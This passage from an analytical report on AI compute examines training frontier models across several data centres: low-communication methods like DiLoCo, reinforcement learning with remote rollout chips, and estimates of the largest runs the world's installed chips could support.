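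The copies still had to keep pace with each other. A Google team removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each group of chips, called a learner, trains without waiting for the others. A central program on ordinary processors collects one fragment at a time from the learners that are ready, waits briefly for any that are nearly ready, and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. If a learner fails, the others keep training.

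The team trained a model with 12 billion parameters using eight learners in four regions of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as when all eight were in one data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, though the team had reserved no extra network capacity and calls the comparison somewhat contrived.

Several of the team's other experiments bear directly on pooled chips:

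- **Mixed hardware.** Four learners used one type of TPU and four used another, and the slowest was at least 18% slower than the fastest. When every learner had to wait for the rest, the system did useful work 84% of the time. Without that rule it did so 100% of the time, with similar model quality.
- **Temporary chips.** The team doubled the number of learners from four to eight for part of a run, imitating chips that become free at night. The run took 25% less time for the same total computing. Ordinary training took 2% longer, because it had to stop and reorganise whenever chips joined.
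- **Failures.** In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, eight learners kept 88% of the computing capacity in useful work. Ordinary training that could drop failed groups managed 58%.

The models in these tests had 2 to 5 billion parameters, and the team used only thousands of real chips.

Averaging becomes less effective as the number of learners grows. One team found that the learners' parameter changes point in almost unrelated directions, so their average is much shorter than any one of them. With 16 learners, it would be about a quarter as long. The team therefore averages length and direction separately, which raised the average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6 with 16 learners. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also treats the loss of quality from averaging as a trade-off for less traffic, and looks for better ways to combine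 the learners' copies of the model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tries to reduce waiting by letting the copies remain slightly different after each exchange. It reports much better use of the chips, with training results comparable to or nearly the same as DiLoCo's.

Compression seems to have a limit of about 4 bits per value. In the Google team's tests, compressing to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09%, to 2 bits by 32% and to 1 bit by 83%. Reddy found that a language model with 70 million parameters tolerated 1 bit, but tested only the early part of its training. On a much smaller task that Reddy trained to completion, the updates needed 5 bits. Reddy also simulated a 1,000-kilometre fibre link and found that training could tolerate the loss of 2% of the exchanges. Errors in a few critical bits, which set the scale for a whole block of values, could still ruin the run.

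Under the Google team's schedule, the two example sites would send one twenty-fourth of the model after each step. At 4 bits per value, that is 167 gigabits every 5.1 seconds, or about 32 Gbit/s. This would use about 8% of the capacity of the 400 Gbit/s link that left the chips idle 89% of the time in synchronous training.

### Does the finished model suffer?

Two models with similar loss may still perform differently once they have been trained to follow instructions. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) point out in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* that most studies of DiLoCo compare only loss and perplexity. In their tests, their version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training even before instruction training.

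The Google team's results are better. Its models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters scored about as well as ordinary ones on text but 0.8 to 2.1 points lower on images. With longer training, on a trillion tokens, the 5-billion-parameter model scored about the same as the ordinary one on both. After further training to follow instructions, it scored lower than the ordinary model on a test of knowledge (18.6 compared with 21.4) but higher on a mathematics test (35.4 compared with 23.8). Such large differences in both directions may be mostly noise.

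### What companies have done

Google has the clearest record of training a frontier model across sites. Shortly after Gemini Ultra's launch in December 2023, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told the trade publication DCD that "it was trained across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Google spread the run partly to protect it from a power failure at one site, and partly because space and power limited the number of chips at each site. It split the model across the chips within each pod of 4,096 TPUs and used data parallelism between pods.

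Kurian did not say how many sites Google used or how far apart they were. According to Patel and colleagues, Google's software could run synchronous training across several campuses in one region. Google had three sites about 15 miles apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several buildings. Epoch AI suspects the buildings were close together, perhaps on a single campus in Ohio, and expects the training took between 5e25 and 5e26 FLOP. Synchronous training across nearby buildings has therefore probably worked for runs about as large as the 3e26 FLOP example in the opening section.

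The longest distance in a large-model test is 1,000 kilometres. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres that far apart in May 2025. This was a test of the method rather than a full frontier run.

Other companies have announced more training across data centres than they have demonstrated. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to connect several very large campuses and train models across the country. Microsoft has since described a network for "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions", which includes its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Neither is evidence that a particular model was trained that way. Amazon's best-documented block of chips for Anthropic is on one campus in Indiana, so it is not evidence of training between distant sites either.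 SpaceX has had difficulties with the links between Colossus 1 and two campuses more than 10 miles away, which suggests that even short connections can cause trouble.

### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI worked out how a developer could spread one synchronous training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the sites.

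| Assumption or result | Value |
|---|---|
| Chips | about 3.7 million GB200s |
| Run | 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days |
| Utilisation | 30% of peak speed at 8 bits |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion active |
| Training text | 2,000 trillion tokens |
| Batch | 1.1 billion tokens |
| Time per step | 4.8 seconds |
| Capacity of each link | 6 Pbit/s in each direction |
| Time per exchange | about 0.22 seconds |

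The exchange takes about 190 milliseconds to send the data, plus 24 milliseconds of light delay. Even without overlap, it would lengthen the run by less than 5%, or about five days.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build, and the racks of chips about $150 billion. The network estimate appears to leave out the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. At 800 Gbit/s per wavelength, the 23 links would need about 345,000 of them. If each cost $10,000, they would add about $3.5 billion, far more than the rest of the network but under 2% of the project.

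Epoch AI concludes that a training run across several data centres is technically feasible, but expects companies to prefer large single campuses as long as they can get enough power. Using several sites requires more permits, adds points of failure and complicates the software. Epoch AI expects companies to spread clusters above 10 gigawatts over sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

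The design has an important gap, because Epoch AI assumes that engineers have already solved the problem of coordinating the chips within each site. Epoch AI's earlier *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* found that with present technology a three-month run could not efficiently exceed about 2e28 FLOP, because moving data within and between chips would begin to take longer than the arithmetic. The 10-gigawatt run is two and a half times that size, so its chips may run well below 30% utilisation even if its fibre network is adequate.

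Someone pooling installed chips would mainly still need to find or lay fibre between the data centres. This could be fairly quick where unused fibre is available. New routes between states need permits and construction, which could take longer than the training run itself.

### The distance between published tests and frontier runs

Low-communication training is much less proven than synchronous training at frontier scale. The Google team's 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, took about 3e22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the 3e26 FLOP in the example run.

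Volunteers and small companies have gone further by combining chips over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could contribute chips, and participants joined and left during the run. The model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in single data centres. If the developers used 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the run took about 6e23 FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the compute in the example.

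Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralised training runs over the internet are growing about 20-fold a year and that the method could work at frontier scale. However, it describes the groups behind these runs as unlikely to gather a frontier amount of computing power this decade. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such groups from hyperscalers that link their own data centres. Hyperscalers already have the chips, so their main uncertainty is whether DiLoCo's small losses at 10 billion parameters stay small at a trillion, with perhaps dozens of copies of the model. A company with enough fibre can avoid that risk by training synchronously.

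### Sites that belong to rival clouds

The five largest sites in the previous section hold about 4.9 million H100e in total, but each belongs to a different company. Joining chips across rival clouds is technically similar to joining one company's sites. The added difficulties are mostly commercial, although some affect the choice of training method.

**Links.** Hyperscalers prefer to build their own long-distance networks, according to Patel and colleagues, so two rivals' data centres may have no private connection with enough capacity. Someone would then have to lease or lay fibre, and both owners would have to allow equipment at their sites. Low-communication training makes the data centres much easier to link. If the two example sites exchanged 4-bit updates every 100 steps, they would send less than 8 Gbit/s on average, which an ordinary 10 Gbit/s business connection could carry.

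**Transfer charges.** Cloud companies commonly charge customers for data that leaves their networks. A 100-day synchronous run at the two example sites would take about 1.7 million steps and send 4 terabytes per step in total. If both clouds charged two cents per gigabyte, the transfers would cost about $130 million, a tenth of the $1.3 billion rent for the chips at October 2026 prices. Cutting traffic 400-fold would reduce the charge to about $330,000. The clouds could also waive it as part of negotiating such a large contract.

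**Security.** With data parallelism or DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model. Encrypting the links protects the parameters in transit, but the chips need them unencrypted to train. The developer therefore has to trust each cloud's staff and security, and the least secure site determines how safe the model is. Developers already accept part of this risk when they let cloud companies serve their models. Training would also expose unfinished models, training data and software.

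A cloud could damage the run as well as leak it, because a faulty update from one site changes the shared model everywhere. Covenant-72B was trained on strangers' computers, which posed the same problem, so its organisers used a system that checked each contribution. A developer working with a few large clouds could use similar checks and rely on contracts to cover the remaining risks.

Each cloud has its own maintenance plans, outages and contract dates. A synchronous run cannot start until the last site is available, and a long outage at one cloud can hold up the chips at all the others. With the Google team's method, a developer could start at one cloud and add others as their chips become free. Each new site would first have to copy the parameters and two further values that the training software keeps for each parameter. For a trillion-parameter model at four bytes per value, that is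 12 terabytes, which takes four minutes to transfer at 400 Gbit/s. The developer would probably also have to change the training settings each time a site is added, because Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate depends on the number of copies of the model.

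## Using scattered and older chips for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training a frontier model, is easier to spread across sites than pretraining because much of its work closely resembles serving users.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem. Each round has four steps:

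1. Many copies of the model attempt the tasks. Developers call each attempt a rollout. It includes everything the model writes and the output of any tools it uses.
2. A program scores each rollout, for example by running tests on the code.
3. A central group of chips, the trainer, adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely.
4. The trainer sends the new parameters, also called weights, to the chips that run the copies.

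SemiAnalysis describes a method called GRPO as the open-source standard for the third step. The model attempts each task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the scores of the other attempts at that task. If all the scores are the same, the task contributes almost nothing to training.

Only the trainer needs fast links between its chips, because it runs forward and backward passes and combines gradients as in pretraining. The model copies that produce rollouts do not communicate with each other, and they send back mostly text. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,096 rollouts per round, each with at most about 32,000 tokens. At four bytes per token, each round produced at most about half a gigabyte.

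### Why chips installed for serving suit rollouts

A group of chips can produce rollouts if it has enough memory for one copy of the model and can receive new weights now and then. In *TensorHub*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a mock model with one trillion parameters across 16 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, the number in two ordinary servers. Sites far too small for pretraining could therefore contribute rollouts.

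Rollouts also took up over 70% of training time in tests by Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, and Ye and colleagues cite cases above 90%. When a model works with tools, much of the computation goes to processing long histories of earlier actions and results. Gao and colleagues found that this input made up 77 to 86% of all tokens. Chips process input tokens in parallel, so an older chip's slow arithmetic holds it back more here than in an ordinary chat.

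Older chips may also produce slightly different numbers from the trainer. The trainer needs the probability that the model gave each token it wrote, and small differences in software or number format distort that probability. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, reduced the mismatch by computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers. This raised the success rate their model was on course to reach, from 52% to 61%.

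In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the rollout chips recorded which experts they had used so that the trainer could use the same ones. Cursor's trainer also used a 4-bit format in part of the forward pass to match fast serving on Blackwell chips. H100s cannot do arithmetic in that format, so a pool that mixed them with Blackwell chips could not use it.

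### Sending a trillion-parameter model to a remote site

Developers rarely need to send all 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model. A 16-bit number stores only about two or three significant digits, and most adjustments in reinforcement learning are too small to change the stored value. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured six open-weight models and found that only 0.6 to 1.2% of the values changed per step early in training. In later steps with two models, about 2% changed.

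The cloud company Fireworks AI produced the rollouts for Cursor's Composer 2. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives an example in which the average update was 1.98% of the size of the full model, which would be about 40 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model.

For comparison, a batch of rollouts for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, took 203 minutes, or 138 minutes with faster software. The table shows how long the transfer would take and what share of the time the remote chips would be idle if they waited for it to finish before starting each 138-minute batch.

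| Connection | Whole model (2 TB) | Idle share | Changes only (40 GB) | Idle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 16% | 32 seconds | 0.4% |
| 400 Gbit/s | 40 seconds | 0.5% | 0.8 seconds | 0.01% |

Real transfers can take longer. Jiang and colleagues needed 87.5 minutes to send a full trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions, because each receiving server downloaded all of it at no more than 5 Gbit/s. Sending only the changes took 2.5 to 5 minutes, even though the researchers changed 3 to 5% of the values, a larger share than changes in real training.

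The public internet can also be fast enough. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* describes a live test over the internet (2026) in which sending only the changes to the model's weights cut the data sent more than a hundredfold without affecting training.

### The cost of old weights

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the trainer waits for the whole batch of rollouts, and the rollout chips then wait for new weights. A few slow rollouts can therefore delay the whole run. In Gao and colleagues' tests, three-quarters of the rollouts finished in the first 30% of the batch's total time.

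Asynchronous systems let both groups of chips keep working, so the trainer receives rollouts from earlier versions of the model. Developers call this delay staleness and usually count it in training steps. Stale rollouts are less useful because they show the successes and mistakes of a model that has since changed. The trainer corrects for this by calculating a ratio for each token:

**ratio = probability of the token under the current weights / probability under the weights that produced it**

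Ratios far from 1 can make training unstable. GRPO therefore limits the effect of tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. As rollouts become staler, more tokens have ratios outside the range and the trainer loses information.

*Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested standard GRPO with rollouts up to 256 model updates old. The older the rollouts were, the more slowly the model learned and the lower its final accuracy. The tokens that GRPO excluded were often those where the model had been least certain, which tend to be the most useful for training. The paper's method excludes only extreme cases. It reduced the share of excluded tokens from 1.22% to 0.06% and matched the accuracy of training on fresh rollouts.

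*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also finds that stale rollouts contain useful information. It traces the damage mainly to low-scoring rollouts containing tokens the current model is already unlikely to write.

| Source | Parameters | Staleness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 1.5 billion | up to 4 steps | same reward as synchronous training |
| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion | up to 8 steps | best of the limits tested |
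| Zheng and colleagues | 1.7 to 32 billion | 256 updates (64 steps) | about the same accuracy as fresh rollouts, with their method |

*GAC* (2026) reports similar results for another correction method. With rollouts 16 steps old, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. Other correction methods scored 4 to 5 points lower, and uncorrected GRPO collapsed at 32 steps.

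Even modest staleness may slow learning, however. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing rollouts up to 8 steps old slowed early learning more than stricter limits did. Khatri and colleagues still preferred an 8-step limit, probably because they compared results by computing time rather than by number of steps. The model learned slightly less per step, but the chips spent less time waiting.

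Long rollouts cause more staleness than distance does. Zheng and colleagues note that a coding task can take over 100 minutes. Fireworks AI, in a post quoted by PulseAugur, described updating the weights on four clusters around the world every 5 to 10 minutes. At that rate, the trainer would complete 10 to 20 updates during a 100-minute rollout. A transfer that takes a few minutes adds at most about one more update. Cursor reduced the problem by loading new weights during rollouts, so the later tokens came from a newer model.

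These tests used fairly small models, mostly on mathematics, so they do not show that a frontier model would tolerate 64 steps of staleness. However, training across sites should rarely require that much.

### Systems that use separate sites or mixed chips

Several groups have already split reinforcement learning in this way:

| Source | Parameters | Trainer | Rollout chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 32 billion | one central cluster | contributors' mixed GPUs around the world |
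| Gao and colleagues | 8 and 32 billion | 16 to 48 H800s, which also produced rollouts | 16 to 64 additional H800s that were also serving users |
| Ye and colleagues | 9 billion | 16 Hopper GPUs | 8 Hopper GPUs of a type made for serving, in a second data centre |
| Jiang and colleagues | up to 1 trillion | 32 GB300s | 64 H100s in another region |
| Cursor | 1.04 trillion | Blackwell GPUs | clusters in the United States and Europe |

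INTELLECT-2 showed that the method works with strangers' computers. Sending 62 gigabytes of weights to all contributors took 14 minutes on average, and the trainer used rollouts about two steps old. Contributors had to supply evidence that they had run the right model, and the organisers could check this evidence up to 100 times faster than the contributors could produce the rollouts. The finished model scored slightly higher than its starting model on a mathematics test (78.8 against 76.6) and a coding test (67.8 against 66.1), but lower on following instructions. The starting model had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement.

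Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, later used 512 H200s to train INTELLECT-3, a mixture-of-experts model with over 100 billion parameters. The company considers asynchronous training the only practical way to scale up reinforcement learning with long rollouts.

Composer 2 is the strongest large-scale evidence that scattered chips can be used for reinforcement learning. Cursor took the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and then ran reinforcement learning across three GPU regions. The rollout clusters downloaded weight changes from ordinary cloud storage, so they needed no direct connection to the trainer. Some services supporting the rollouts failed during the run without stopping the trainer. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own coding test, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, although part of the gain came from the extra training on code.

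Coding rollouts also need many ordinary processors to run the programs the model writes. Cursor spread this work over four regions, with hundreds of thousands of isolated environments in each cluster. Someone pooling scattered accelerators would have to find this capacity too.

Rollouts can also use capacity that pretraining cannot, such as the interruptible GPUs on which ByteDance runs them. When ByteDance reclaims some of these GPUs, the trainer loses the unfinished rollouts but can continue with the rest. In their two-site test, Ye and colleagues reduced the time per training step from 68 to 60 seconds by sending the weights between the sites only once and then copying them locally.

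Gao and colleagues ran rollouts on GPUs that were also serving users. They replayed a day of real requests on eight GPUs and found that the chips used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. The replay used a model with only 8 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how much spare capacity a frontier developer's busy chips would have. The researchers' system keeps both the serving model and the rollout model in memory and gives users' requests priority. It trained 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as systems with a fixed set of GPUs, while staying within its limits on response times. It also avoids the time lost in switching whole groups of chips between serving and training each night.

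### How much of training consists of rollouts

Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the model produces *g* tokens for every token the trainer uses, rollouts account for this share of the arithmetic:

**rollout share = 2g / (2g + 6)**

If the trainer uses every token once, generating rollouts takes 25% of the compute. That share rises when developers discard rollouts, for example because all attempts at a task received the same score. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, the model produced up to 5.7 times as many rollouts as the trainer needed for a step, which would raise the share to 66%.

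Jaghouar and colleagues report that rollouts used about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer, or 82% of the total. By the formula, that ratio would require generating more than 13 tokens for each one used in training, so the figure may partly reflect the chips' capacity rather than the arithmetic they performed. Chips that generate text often wait for memory, so their share of the chips can be much larger than their share of the arithmetic.

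Frontier developers do not publish what share of their total training compute goes to rollouts. Khatri and colleagues report that in early 2025, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took only 3.75% as much computing as the model's pretraining. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. For Composer 2 and its successor, 85% of the computing behind the improvements went to reinforcement learning, according to a Fireworks AI post quoted in PulseAugur's *Fireworks AI enables training of trillion-parameter MoE models*. That figure appears to exclude the original pretraining of Kimi K2.5.

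If a frontier developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and rollouts took up 80% of the reinforcement learning compute, rollouts would account for 40% of all training compute. At DeepSeek-R1-Zero's proportions, they would account for about 3%.

### What counts as one run

Composer 2 shows why it is hard to decide what counts as part of a run. One company pretrained the base model, another trained it further, and a third ran the rollouts. Cursor then built Composer 2.5 on the same base. Counting only the trainer would leave out much of the computing that produced Composer 2, but counting everything would include work that several models share.

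Suppose a trainer with 100,000 H100e runs for 100 days at 35% utilisation, and another 450,000 H100e at scattered sites produce rollouts at 10% utilisation. The base model took 3e26 FLOP to pretrain.

| What counts | Size of the run |
|---|---|
| Trainer only | 3.0e26 FLOP |
| Trainer and rollouts | 6.9e26 FLOP |
| Trainer, rollouts and pretraining | 9.9e26 FLOP |

Anthropic's figure for its 2026 models includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Rollouts belong in such a total because training cannot proceed without them. It is less clear whether to include text that an older model wrote months earlier, especially if training can work with very stale rollouts. What developers and regulators count can also determine whether a run crosses a legal threshold.

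Under the broader definition, far more of the installed stock is usable. The trainer still needs a large site or a well-connected group of sites, but the rollout chips can be anywhere, provided they have enough memory and a modest connection. In the example, the rollout chips increase the run from 100,000 to 550,000 H100e.

A developer cannot keep adding rollout chips indefinitely, because the trainer can process only so many rollouts. More reinforcement learning also brings diminishing returns. Khatri and colleagues fitted the following curve to runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours:

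**gain = maximum gain / (1 + (M / C)^B)**

Here *C* is the amount of computing used, *M* is the amount that produces half the maximum gain, and *B* determines how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, increasing *C* from *M* to 4*M* raises the gain from 50% to 80% of the maximum, and another fourfold increase raises it to 94%. Larger models and larger batches raised the maximum in the experiments, so a developer with many scattered chips would also need a stronger base model or better training methods to make full use of the chips.

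## How large a run the existing stock allows

One H100e running for 100 days at 30% utilisation performs 1e15 × 0.3 × 8.64e6 FLOP, or about 2.6e21. Multiplying this by the number of chips in a pool gives the largest run the pool could complete in that time if every chip took part. The earlier examples assumed 35% utilisation, but that requires uniform chips and a good network, and a very large pool is unlikely to have both.

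### From one site to the whole world

| Pool | End of 2025, million H100e | 100-day run, FLOP | Autumn 2026, million H100e | 100-day run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large site | 0.5 | 1.3e27 | 1.475 | 3.8e27 |
| One developer (OpenAI) | 1.74 | 4.5e27 | about 4.5 | 1.2e28 |
| Google's whole fleet | 4 | 1.0e28 | about 7 | 1.8e28 |
| The world | 16 | 4.1e28 | about 33 | 8.6e28 |

The site in the 2025 column is roughly the size of Amazon's Project Rainier at the time. The figures for Google and the world assume that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. If the delay is two quarters, the world had only 12 million H100e running at the end of 2025, enough for 3.1e28 FLOP.

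The site figure for autumn 2026 is Epoch AI's direct estimate for Colossus 2 in late November. The other three figures are extrapolations to the end of September.

OpenAI has not disclosed its capacity for 2026. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If OpenAI adds only GB200s to its 1.9 gigawatts, it will have 5.5 to 6.6 million H100e by then, and steady growth would put it at 4.1 to 4.8 million in September. Epoch AI's Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year, and chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective annually. Together, these rates imply a similar number, 4.8 million.

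Google's total is based on its TPU purchases. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. If the first quarter resembled the second, Google added about 2 million H100e in the first half of the year to the 5 million it had bought by the end of 2025. This estimate excludes new Nvidia chips, which would raise the total, and doesn't subtract any TPUs that Broadcom delivered to other companies, which would lower it.

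The world figure assumes that quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold per year, and that the 33 million H100e sold by June were running by September. Jason Li supports this extrapolation in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, where he found that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 would grow to 42 million a year later, which matches the extrapolation. The longer-run growth rate of 3.3-fold per year in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* would put the number in operation at about 36 million. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 large sites equal about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed computing power, which implies a higher total of 44 million. But some of those sites were still under construction in July, so the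 percentage may compare future capacity with present capacity.

The largest possible run also varies greatly by country. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It could complete a run of about 2.7e26 FLOP in 100 days.

### What a real pool would lose

The assumed 30% utilisation already accounts for much of the loss from failures and mixed hardware. A large mixed pool would reach 25 to 32%, based on the test results given earlier.

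A run on millions of chips would fail more often than Meta's test on 98,000 H100s. In the Google team's simulation of 1.2 million chips, ordinary training that could drop failed groups kept only 58% of the capacity doing useful work, which would bring utilisation down to 20 to 23%. With eight groups training independently, 88% of the capacity did useful work, although combining their results can reduce model quality somewhat.

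Unavailable chips matter more. The next table uses 25% utilisation for all pools except the single site, where the hardware is more uniform.

| Pool | Chips left out | Usable, million H100e | 100-day run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | a tenth, as spares or under repair | 1.3 | 3.4e27 |
| OpenAI | half, still serving users | 2.25 | 4.9e27 |
| Google | half, committed to its cloud business | 3.5 | 7.6e27 |
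| The world | all chips outside the 60 or so largest sites | 12 | 2.6e28 |

Each row is still generous about how many chips would be available. At Colossus 2, SpaceX's tenants would have to give up their chips. Google would have to use the chips that select its ads and run its search engine, as well as those of its AI lab. The world figure requires rival companies, some in China, to join one run, and it includes sites that were unfinished in July.

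Many of the chips outside the largest sites could produce rollouts for reinforcement learning, so a developer that counts both stages of training could exceed the figures in the last column.

These losses reduce the world's ceiling by about 70% and Colossus 2's by about 10%. Actual runs are much smaller than even these reduced ceilings.

### Lower precision and longer runs

Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed of most chips, and running for longer raises the total in proportion. For 4.5 million H100e at 30% utilisation, the results are:

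| Arithmetic | 100 days | 200 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.2e28 | 2.3e28 | 4.3e28 |
| 8-bit | 2.3e28 | 4.7e28 | 8.5e28 |

A developer can hope for at most a doubling from 8-bit arithmetic, and in practice the gain is smaller because parts of the calculation stay at higher precision and faster arithmetic leaves the chips waiting longer for data. Nvidia's two layouts for DeepSeek-V3 did much of their arithmetic at 8 bits, yet reached a smaller share of the chips' 16-bit peak than Meta's cluster did with a different model.

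Counting chips in H100e will overstate the largest possible 16-bit run as Nvidia's Rubin chips enter the stock. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, writes in a comment under backslashN's post that Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, whereas older chips are only twice as fast at 8 bits. Because Epoch AI rates chips by their 8-bit speed, a Rubin chip would then deliver less than half the 16-bit speed that its H100e rating suggests.

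A longer run has a hidden cost when the fleet is growing. Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date and can use only the chips it has when the run begins. Starting early gives it more time but fewer chips. The total is largest when:

**duration in years = 1 / ln(annual growth factor)**

For a fleet that grows fourfold each year, the best duration is about 260 days. Improvements in training methods shorten it, because a run that starts later can also use newer methods. If those improvements are worth another threefold per year, the combined growth factor is 12 and the best duration falls to about 150 days. A developer that can add chips during the run has less reason to wait, but changing the training method midway is harder. A year-long run would often produce a worse model than a shorter one that started later.

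### The largest runs so far

Frontier developers usually keep the size of their runs secret for competitive reasons, so most figures are outside estimates.

| Model | Training FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | below 1e26 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | 5e25 to 5e26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5e26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | below 1e26 | Anthropic |
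| Claude Fable 5.0 (2026) | about 3e26 | Nesov's guess |
| A planned Anthropic model (2027) | about 1.5e27 | Nesov's guess |

Grok 4 came closest to the largest run its site allowed. Colossus 1 held 200,000 H100e from February 2025, according to Epoch AI. At 30% utilisation, a run of 5e26 FLOP would have occupied all of them for 96 days. xAI had few users compared with OpenAI, so it could more easily devote a whole site to one model.

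Anthropic's runs have been much smaller. The company told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, March 2025). At 30% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys about 1.6e25 FLOP.

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He said that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some were well below 1e26 and that outsiders generally overestimate the computing behind Claude, according to IT之家's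 *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. That fleet could perform 1e26 FLOP in a little over three days at 30% utilisation, and Colossus 2 as it stood in November 2026 could do so in less than three days.

The statement has limits as evidence about the largest runs. It doesn't rule out a few larger runs, such as the one Nesov guesses for Fable 5.0. McCandlish also said that Anthropic considers its training more efficient than its competitors', so other companies may have used more computing for models of similar ability. And if a smaller model learned from a larger one's output, the computing total for the smaller model could leave out most of the computing behind it.

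The statement also casts doubt on the outside estimates. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3e26 FLOP at 8 bits. Afterward, he halved his FLOP estimate and guessed that Anthropic had used 16-bit arithmetic. His guesses for Fable 5.0 and its successor could be wrong by as much. Even if the successor takes 1.5e27 FLOP, that is 40% of what Colossus 2 could perform in 100 days and less than 2% of the world's ceiling.

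### Why runs stay far below the ceiling

A developer with a very large fleet can still end up with training runs of ordinary size, because it divides its capacity among several uses and models. OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.39 to 1.74 million H100e during 2025, an average of about 0.9 million if growth was steady. At 30% utilisation, a fleet of that average size performs 8.5e27 FLOP in a year. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's computing, and experiments probably took most of the rest. If a quarter of the half not used for serving went to final training runs, those runs used about 1.1e27 FLOP in total, or an average of about 2e26 each for five models. The quarter and the five models are illustrative assumptions.

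Experiments compete with the final run for chips because they make that run more efficient. Epoch AI notes that a million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A developer can use that capacity to compare many designs, and finding one that halves the computing needed for a given result is worth as much as doubling the number of chips. Nesov guesses that the training methods that became available during 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in computing.

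Reinforcement learning can improve a model without a larger pretraining run. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic did not test all the models under the same conditions, so small differences may mean little.

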